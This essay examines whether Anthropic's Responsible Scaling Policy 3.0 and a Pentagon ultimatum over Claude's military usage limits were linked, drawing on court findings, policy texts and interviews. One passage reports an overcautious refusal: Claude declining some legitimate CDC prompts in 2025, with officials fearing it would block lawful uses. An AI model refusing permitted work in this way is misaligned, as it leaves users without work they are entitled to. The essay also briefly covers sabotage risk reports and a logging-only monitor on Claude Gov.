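# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 and the Pentagon ultimatum of 24 February 2026: were they linked?

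## The two policies and the parties

On 24 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The new version dropped the company's pledge to stop training models that it could not make safe. The same day Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to open the company's AI model, Claude, to "all lawful uses" by the military or face penalties. The ultimatum may have caused the policy change, the dispute with the Pentagon may have influenced the release date, or both events may have grown out of the same political and commercial pressures without either causing the other.

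The answers need not agree. A company can hurry a document out, or hold it back, without changing a word of it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic develops AI models, researches their safety and publicly advocates for AI safety. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from enormous datasets, answers in ordinary language and, given tools, can carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. Most of the undisputed facts about the company's work for the government come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the penalties.

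US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, called the Department of War in government and court documents of 2026) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It gets the models through partner companies such as Palantir, a software firm that had built Claude into its work on classified networks. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work before the dispute began.

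On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with several leading AI developers in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to build prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling. Anthropic differed from them in its place on classified systems. In February 2026 Claude was the only model the military used for its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*.

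That headline also shows how the two events of 24 February came to look like one. Axios used "AI safeguards" to mean the limits in Anthropic's contract terms on what the military may do with Claude. In its post about RSP 3.0 that day, Anthropic (2026) used "safeguards" to mean the protections it builds around its models, such as filters against bioweapon requests and defenses against theft. The contract limits belong to the company's usage policy and the protections to the RSP, but anyone who read both pieces could conclude that Hegseth had told Anthropic to drop its safeguards and that Anthropic had promptly done so.

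### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The RSP sets out which models Anthropic may train and release, and what protections the company must have in place first. Anthropic published the original version in September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force until 24 February 2026. Nobody outside the company enforces the policy. The board of directors approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also receives Anthropic's safety assessments.

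The earlier versions rest on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability (a Capability Threshold), Anthropic must have a certain set of protections (the Required Safeguards) in place. Anthropic grouped the protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with one standard for deployment (stopping users from misusing the model) and one for security (stopping thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model). ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. ASL-3 required that a model withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that its weights be safe from most attackers short of a determined state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for some models in May 2025. It left the higher levels largely undefined.

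To keep a newly tested model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model fell well short of every threshold. If it could not show this, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed one.

The pause pledge applied if the protections were not ready. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could first approve interim measures that were quicker to set up and gave the same assurance. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also stop work on any equally capable model: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The training pause depended only on security. If a model had good security but poor misuse filters, Anthropic could not release it but could continue training its successor.

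People disagree about how firm the pledge was. Anthropic's summary of version 2.2 described the RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic damage until adequate protections were in place, which sounds unconditional. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an exception in a footnote. If a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, and they had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They also note that the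 pledge still made it harder to go ahead, because a company that breaks a public promise has to explain itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the pledge and turned the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has revised the text several times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

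### The usage policy

Anthropic's current public *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits a prompt to Claude, from people with a chatbot account to companies that build products on the model. Among other things, it forbids them to use Claude to develop weapons, run targeting software or track people without their consent. Anthropic monitors ordinary customers for violations and can suspend their accounts.

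A clause already in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of June 2024 lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining protections adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described an early set of exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence but kept the bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the military's terms were much looser, permitting offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the court found that at all times they "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop.

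The court called Anthropic's military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the military uses Claude. On the commercial version of Claude, automatic safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see those scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The dispute was therefore about a contractual promise, and the RSP had no bearing on whether the Pentagon would have to make it.

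### Two cases

Suppose Anthropic's testers suspect that a new model could help a novice make a bioweapon. Version 2.2 of the RSP sets the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic compares what these people could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year. If it cannot rule out the danger, the ASL-3 standards apply. Expert testers then have to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. If it is not, the interim measures, the withdrawal and the pause follow in turn.

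Under RSP 3.0, much the same protections apply to the same model. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 measures for this threat whatever its competitors do, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing protection. However, RSP 3.0 drops the promise to stop if the protections fall short.

The usage policy also matters here, but only after Anthropic has released the model. It forbids the novice to ask, and it lets Anthropic close the novice's account. It does not cover whether Anthropic should have released the model.

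RSP 2.2 has no rule that would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to choose targets and strike them with no human involved. Its thresholds cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research, and it puts cyberattacks on a watch list. The thresholds are based on what a model can do, regardless of who the customer is, so a model with all the required protections would comply with the RSP even in an armed drone. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the RSP. RSP 3.0 has no rule against such use either.

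The usage policy rules out the request because it bans lethal autonomous warfare. The "all lawful uses" term would remove that ban, leaving the law as the only limit in the contract. If the Pentagon went ahead despite the ban, Anthropic might never find out.

Anthropic could therefore have agreed to the Pentagon's term without changing RSP 2.2. It dropped the pause pledge and refused the term. Dropping the pledge gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for, which counts against reading RSP 3.0 as a concession to the ultimatum but has no bearing on why Anthropic chose that release date.

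### Military and government use in the two RSP texts

Neither version of the RSP has a clause on military use or a rule about which governments Anthropic may serve, though both mention governments in other roles. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. That version also mentions state weapons programs that might misuse a model and state hackers who might steal one.

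Version 3.0 drops the promise to notify the government, which would be an odd way to please the Pentagon. In it, Anthropic says the risk of sabotage by AI may one day extend to systems "deployed within government and other high-stakes settings". It also lists weapons development among the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power, and national security restrictions as one reason to redact parts of its published risk reports. None of this limits or loosens what an army may do with Claude. In both versions, Anthropic refers readers to the usage policy for harms outside the RSP's scope.

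The two policies overlap in places. When Anthropic first wrote exceptions for government agencies, it applied them only to models at ASL-2. The ASL-2 standard in version 2.2 requires the company to enforce a usage policy that restricts the most harmful uses, including generating content that could cause "direct and severe harm to individuals". A contract with no limits beyond the law might have been hard to reconcile with that requirement, and version 3.0 does not repeat it. This is a possible textual link, but a weak one. The requirement concerns content that the model generates, and version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls offered equal assurance. The military's terms also already permitted offensive cyber operations while version 2.2 was in force.

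### The two threats

Hegseth threatened two penalties. One was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts its products out of sensitive military systems. Congress created the power after concerns in 2010 about attacks through the global technology industry, and defined the risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert such a system. The law does not authorize the secretary to bar a company from other agencies or to make every defense contractor stop dealing with it, as the court noted when it ruled on Hegseth's use of the power.

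The other was the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea would be to force Anthropic to adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, meaning the limits in the usage policy.

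## How Anthropic came to drop its pause pledge, February 2025 to February 2026

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite that became RSP 3.0. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to AI companies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, with the RSP as his main job. Speaking for himself, he defended the new version at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day it came out. He writes that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum, and wishes it had gone a lot faster.

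Two colleagues give dates that fit his. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that executives had discussed the change for nearly a year, which would put their first talks in the spring of 2025.

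Anthropic was also loosening the old policy piece by piece. In October 2024 it widened the exception that let it lower its requirements if a rival was reckless. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop thefts by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. The policy's changelog records each of these changes, so it shows without relying on any employee's account that Anthropic was relaxing commitments it found impractical long before the ultimatum.

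Anthropic was also testing part of the replacement in 2025. It wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and asked METR to review it. METR (2025) describes reading the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff, and interviewing key employees. The Risk Reports in RSP 3.0 follow the same pattern. METR's account is good outside evidence that this part of the policy goes back to 2025, though it doesn't show when Anthropic decided to give up the pledge.

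### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when its models crossed the thresholds, and to use that evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act too. But the tests were never that clear. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that its newest model fell short of the bioweapons threshold, though it could not show that the model was dangerous either. When it announced RSP 3.0, Anthropic said that its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, but that this was not enough to prove a high risk. The results of a long laboratory trial that the company supported were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Evidence like this was enough for Anthropic to take precautions with its own models, but it gave the company little to persuade anyone else with.

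The same problem also affected the thresholds for AI research. On 10 February 2026, in its public log of RSP decisions, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. This entry deserves more weight than the explanations of 24 February, because Anthropic published it before it had a policy change to defend in public.

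A second reason was the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels. For models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required at least enough security to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights. In its announcement, the company cited the research organization RAND, which had said that the highest security level it had defined was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready except to stop development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit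 of the policy.

Karnofsky is most critical of the old rules' effects inside the company. If Anthropic had declared a model to be past one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause alone, so staff felt great pressure to conclude that the model fell short. He does not think they made unreasonable calls, but he did not want the pressure to continue. He also thinks the rules came to hurt planning. ASL-3 had been a difficult but achievable target, and teams with other priorities cooperated on filters against bioweapon requests in order to meet it. For ASL-4, the company had to choose between long shots and gradual improvement in the hope that the deadline would not come soon.

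Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It wrote that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that the subject had so far made little progress at the US federal level.

The last reason was competition. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem in the introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It says that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Kaplan made the same argument to TIME, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

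In its announcement, Anthropic presents the unclear tests, the politics and the unreachable safeguards as one combined problem, while Karnofsky puts design flaws "first and foremost" and says that the poor prospects for regulation are not new. He distinguishes his own view from the leadership's and believes both are sincerely held.

This matters for the theory that the policy change and the ultimatum grew out of the same political pressures. On the company's account, political dislike of AI regulation in Washington helped end the pledge. Karnofsky's account gives the theory less support, but still some, because he concedes that things might be different if there were strong political will to slow AI down. A political climate that had lasted a year or more can help explain why the pledge became unworkable, but not why Anthropic dropped it in one particular month. When Karnofsky and the company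 refer to the climate, they mean the absence of safety laws, and neither mentions the Pentagon.

### What RSP 3.0 removed, kept and added

The main differences between the two versions are these:

| | Version 2.2 | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model; a training pause if security falls short | No general pause; a promise to delay in two situations |
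| Security against foreign states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI research thresholds | Two, the lower one set at the work of an entry-level researcher | One, set at two years of AI progress in a single year |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Published risk documents | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
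| Outside review | Advice from experts | A published review, required in narrow cases |

Anthropic kept much of the old policy, including the ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for anonymous complaints and the yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

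The word "delay" also remains, in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could do or dramatically accelerate the work of a top research team. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until it matches their standard of safety.

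Suppose instead that Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from such a model, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise applies and it does not have to delay. Anthropic cites this kind of race as its reason for the rewrite. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still choose to pause, as it spelled out in a later version.

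The rest of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help a team with expert backing create a weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and send policymakers its ideas for detecting such threats early. Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or steal it.

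Anthropic replaced the old requirements for future models with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The first list included launching unconventional security research projects, developing automated attacks on its own safeguards that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, and keeping central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct. Anthropic promises to grade itself publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. It met two goals within six weeks, including the launch of the security projects, so at least some goals cannot have been very far from complete when it set them.

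The Risk Reports cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those, including, at a minimum, any that it uses for large-scale research without human direction. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its protections and explain why the benefits justify it. If it argues that a high risk is acceptable partly because rivals impose it anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old exception for reckless rivals carried similar duties, which RSP 3.0 turns into reporting requirements.

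External review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that could do or greatly accelerate the work of a top research team, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. None of its models met the first condition in February 2026. Karnofsky admits that the bar would ideally be lower, but says the company had almost no experience with such reviews and would have little recourse against an unreasonable one. Anthropic still arranged a voluntary review of its first Risk Report. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of one section, in which Anthropic argues that its models pose very little catastrophic risk through automating research.

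Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to support it, largely because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Chris Painter of METR told TIME he feared that losing the old thresholds would have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. He liked the emphasis on public risk reporting.

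### Was the pledge ever binding?

A year of internal complaints is enough to explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge if the pledge never really bound the company, but there is more reason to look for outside pressure if it did.

Critics have good evidence that people were led to believe Anthropic would pause if its safety procedures fell behind. In the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote in bold type that its scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" whenever this happened. When a critic complained that the policy left it unclear when the company would actually pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the critic had evidently not read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. By his account, some said they were ready to pause if they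 could not protect their models from state hackers, and employees urged him to hold the company to its thresholds.

Hubinger now says he was only defending the clarity of the text, which did set out the conditions for a pause, and that he always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation. Habryka answers that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He compares such a company to a website that promises never to share private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them.

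Karnofsky says in his defense that he never saw a pause by one company as the aim. In his earlier writing on such policies, he had recommended escape clauses for when a developer without similar rules was close to building a more capable model. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent and directs his complaint at other employees. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Thomas goes further, saying that much of the original text, and much of what employees said in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgment, including his own.

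The escape clause in version 2.2 helps Anthropic less than it might seem to, because it depended on what a reckless rival did. Mowshowitz points out that under RSP 3.0, Anthropic is willing to cross the threshold first. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless, but now it starts with looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

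Anthropic did not use the clause either. Karnofsky considered drafting the new policy and holding it back until the company had to invoke the clause, but decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible safety plans in the meantime. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. Anthropic instead changed the policy through its ordinary amendment procedure.

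One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that nobody should call this a natural revision of a living document, because the promise to pause was the core of the policy and people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that he would expect any new kind of risk policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Habryka's account of what people were told is the more convincing one, since an Anthropic employee largely agrees with it. But the company always had the power to amend the promise, and by early 2026 the man in charge of rewriting it had wanted to drop it for a year. Anthropic's decision can therefore be explained without a threat from the Pentagon.

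### The final months

The policy text was well advanced by the end of 2025. Thomas wrote after the release that drafts "pretty similar" to the final policy had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Mowshowitz quoted him on 1 April, so the drafts must have been circulating by 1 January at the latest, and probably by late November. Painter had reviewed an early draft, and Karnofsky mentions private feedback on previews. The drafts and their dates are not public.

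The last steps are harder to date. Kaplan told TIME that Amodei reached his decision in February 2026, but TIME itself wrote only that the company had decided on the overhaul "in recent months". Both can be true if the executives had settled the direction earlier and Amodei gave his final approval in February.

The board approved the new policy unanimously, but Anthropic has not published the date of the vote or of its consultation with the Trust. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", but does not say who confirmed it. Under the amendment rule, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change before the board approves it, so if Kaplan is right about Amodei, the vote probably also fell between 1 and 24 February.

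Anthropic's log shows that the company was still applying version 2.2 when it made its decision on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, two weeks before it replaced that version. A company has to follow its policy until a new one takes effect, so this is not a sign that Amodei was undecided. The log also shows that in February Anthropic gave its staff new rules for reporting violations, which it says align with RSP 3.0. If staff received the rules early in the month, Anthropic must already have been confident that the new policy was coming. But it has not said on which day they received them, and it did not publish the rules until 24 March.

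The date of Kaplan's interview is not public either. TIME posted its article at 3 p.m. Eastern time on 24 February, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki entry about the article. Kaplan must have spoken to the magazine before then, possibly weeks earlier or that morning.

Karnofsky explained why Anthropic did not wait longer. He wrote that the old policy was distorting its safety work every day, and that he wanted the new reports to start maturing so that other companies might copy them. He also wrote that a change at the last possible moment would have looked worse, and that this moment might not be far off. These are reasons to publish in early 2026 rather than a year later, but not on any particular day.

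Almost all of this testimony comes from people who work for Anthropic. One commenter complained that hardly anyone discussing the post had mentioned that Karnofsky stands to become extremely rich, through his marriage, if the company goes public. There is less independent evidence, mainly METR's work on the 2025 pilot and Painter's reading of an early draft, and METR is not a complete outsider because it helped invent this kind of policy. Anthropic also wrote the dated entries in its log, but it published many of them before anyone had asked about a link.

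Even so, the insiders are believable about when the work began. Thomas gives his dates in the same reply in which he criticizes his employer, and any colleague who had seen the drafts could have contradicted him. The release also suggests long preparation. Anthropic published its first Roadmap and first Risk Report along with the policy, and Karnofsky describes going through the Roadmap's goals one by one, asking who would have to do the work and whether they thought it feasible. The company could not have produced all this in response to a demand that Hegseth made the same day.

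None of this rules out that the contract dispute, already under way in February, affected Amodei's final approval or the choice of release date. The only source for when he made his decision is Kaplan, who gave only the month.

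## How the contract dispute reached an ultimatum, autumn 2025 to 24 February 2026

While preparing RSP 3.0, Anthropic was also negotiating with the Pentagon. The talks began in autumn 2025 over GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic it had to remove all its usage restrictions, according to facts that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed. It wanted to replace them with a clause letting the military, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

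Anthropic says in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the filing that opened its lawsuit, that later in 2025 the Pentagon widened its demand to include the same term in every current and future deployment of Claude. Until then, the company could have stayed off GenAI.mil and kept its existing work, but now its place on the classified networks also depended on accepting the term.

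### The missile question

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also leading the talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 they argued over the restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language. The court found the private negotiations consistently respectful, but the two sides give very different accounts of one exchange near the start.

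In early December, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead the company to refuse Claude's help against a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two versions of the reply. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael. People familiar with Anthropic's view said that the company had offered an exception for missile defense, and its spokesman called the other version "patently false".

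A defense official told much the same story in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), but said the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting was in January. December is more likely, because Michael described in a court declaration a negotiating meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions.

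Michael later used this to argue that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic also says every draft it proposed allowed missile defense. This makes its account of what it offered in writing more convincing, but does not settle what Amodei said aloud. An offhand "call us and we'll work it out" would have alarmed a defense official even if the drafts allowed missile defense.

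### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January

In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand a rule for all AI suppliers (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions.

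According to Defense One (2026), the new clause would require the military's use of AI to meet the same legal standard as its use of force in general, whether or not a human was involved, rather than a higher standard specific to AI.

Michael had little room to compromise after 9 January, because an exception for Anthropic would have broken the rule in his own department's memorandum. But the memorandum's 180-day period ran until 8 July, so Hegseth had some other reason for setting the deadline at 27 February.

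In a speech at SpaceX in Texas three days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth rejected AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He also announced that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil. OpenAI followed in early February, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the four contractors not on the platform.

The emails from this period became public at the end of June. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes one from January in which Michael, after weeks of silence, hoped to hear Amodei's "revised POV". Amodei instead repeated his limits, and on 15 January he sent a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed guardrails. He wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. In other emails, Michael called the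 guardrails "just not workable", offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles" and said the Pentagon saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

That last remark shows that Michael did not accept the distinction between defense and attack on which the missile exception rested. Anthropic was prepared to allow automation for defense but restrict it for attack.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

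Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. It kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and gave different reasons for each ban.

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on technical grounds. It had never trained or tested Claude for that use. In its complaint, Anthropic points out that a model like Claude can state false things confidently and can answer the same question differently each time, because it generates answers by sampling from probabilities. An analyst who reads an intelligence summary can catch such a mistake, but if Claude controls a weapon and no human reviews its decisions, the mistake may kill someone. The company limited its objection to Claude's present abilities, so a more reliable model might one day resolve it.

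The Pentagon could answer that it tests models too. It and the cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, without Anthropic's supervision. If the only question were whether Claude was good enough, the military would have some claim to decide for itself.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly legal. The "all lawful uses" term would not prevent much of the surveillance Anthropic feared if that surveillance was already legal. US agencies can lawfully gather a great deal about Americans, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's argument that powerful AI can combine scattered public data, such as location records, browsing history and social connections, into a comprehensive picture of any citizen's life. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could do this to a whole population.

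Amodei made this point to Michael directly, noting that US law permits domestic surveillance. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models would make such errors rarer, but they would also make the surveillance more powerful, so this restriction does not depend on Claude's current weaknesses the way the other restriction does.

The company also objected on principle, telling the court that giving up limits it considered essential would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

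### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument, as Michael put it, was that the government, not individual technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech*, a senior Pentagon official said that the military was responsible for using Claude legally and needed tools without built-in limitations. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on military power, and a supplier that adds its own limits is making policy without having been elected.

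The argument is serious even to someone who shares Anthropic's worries. If a company can forbid a lawful use because it thinks the law is out of date, another company could do the same for reasons the public would like much less. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon remained free to buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it decided Claude was unsuitable, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to control the Pentagon's operations.

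The Pentagon could not quickly replace Anthropic. Officials admitted that the other companies' models were behind for specialized government work, and no rival was ready to take over on the classified systems. Anthropic's contractual limits therefore mattered more than they would have if the Pentagon had four interchangeable suppliers.

Officials also complained that it was unclear exactly where the two restrictions began. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official described a considerable gray area and said the Pentagon could not be expected to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or tolerate Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them. Another official told Albergotti, "You can’t lead tactical ops by exception."

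The published descriptions of the restrictions give this complaint some support. The court refers to "lethal autonomous warfare", while Axios describes a ban on developing weapons that fire without human involvement. Engineers who used Claude to write software for an autonomous drone might break the second rule without breaking the first. The Pentagon's plans would also have raised borderline cases. One project in Hegseth's memorandum was to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Suppose such an agent proposed a target every ten seconds and an officer approved each one. A human would be involved, but whether the system counted as autonomous would depend on the wording of the contract.

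The two sides were exchanging drafts, and careful drafting can settle many questions like this. The court found that the existing restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government consistently praised Claude. Amodei told Hegseth that the restrictions had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work. This record is strong evidence that the restrictions had caused little trouble in past uses of Claude, but weaker evidence that they would cause little trouble in the much broader uses Hegseth was ordering.

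As an example of unexpected refusals, the government later cited a 2025 incident in which Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which is more prone to refuse such requests than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can hinder its users, but the cause was the model's behavior, and rewriting the military's contract would not have prevented it.

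The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. If so, the two sides were fighting over things neither planned to do. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, said the dispute arose because the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable supplier and Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would misuse its technology. Each wanted a contract that would protect it if the other changed its mind.

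Judges have disagreed about what the Pentagon's worries justified. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### The quarrel over the Maduro raid

In January US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the military used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The senior administration official who spoke to Axios said an Anthropic executive afterwards asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had played a part. The official said the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot during the raid. Albergotti writes that a senior Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

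Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The accounts could be partly reconciled if an Anthropic employee asked a technical question that someone at Palantir took as criticism. Michael gave the Pentagon's version in a declaration to the court but did not name the executive. The court noted that the government's records do not show whether the question concerned Claude's performance, the morality or legality of the raid, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use of Claude. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it imposed any penalty, that Anthropic had no objection.

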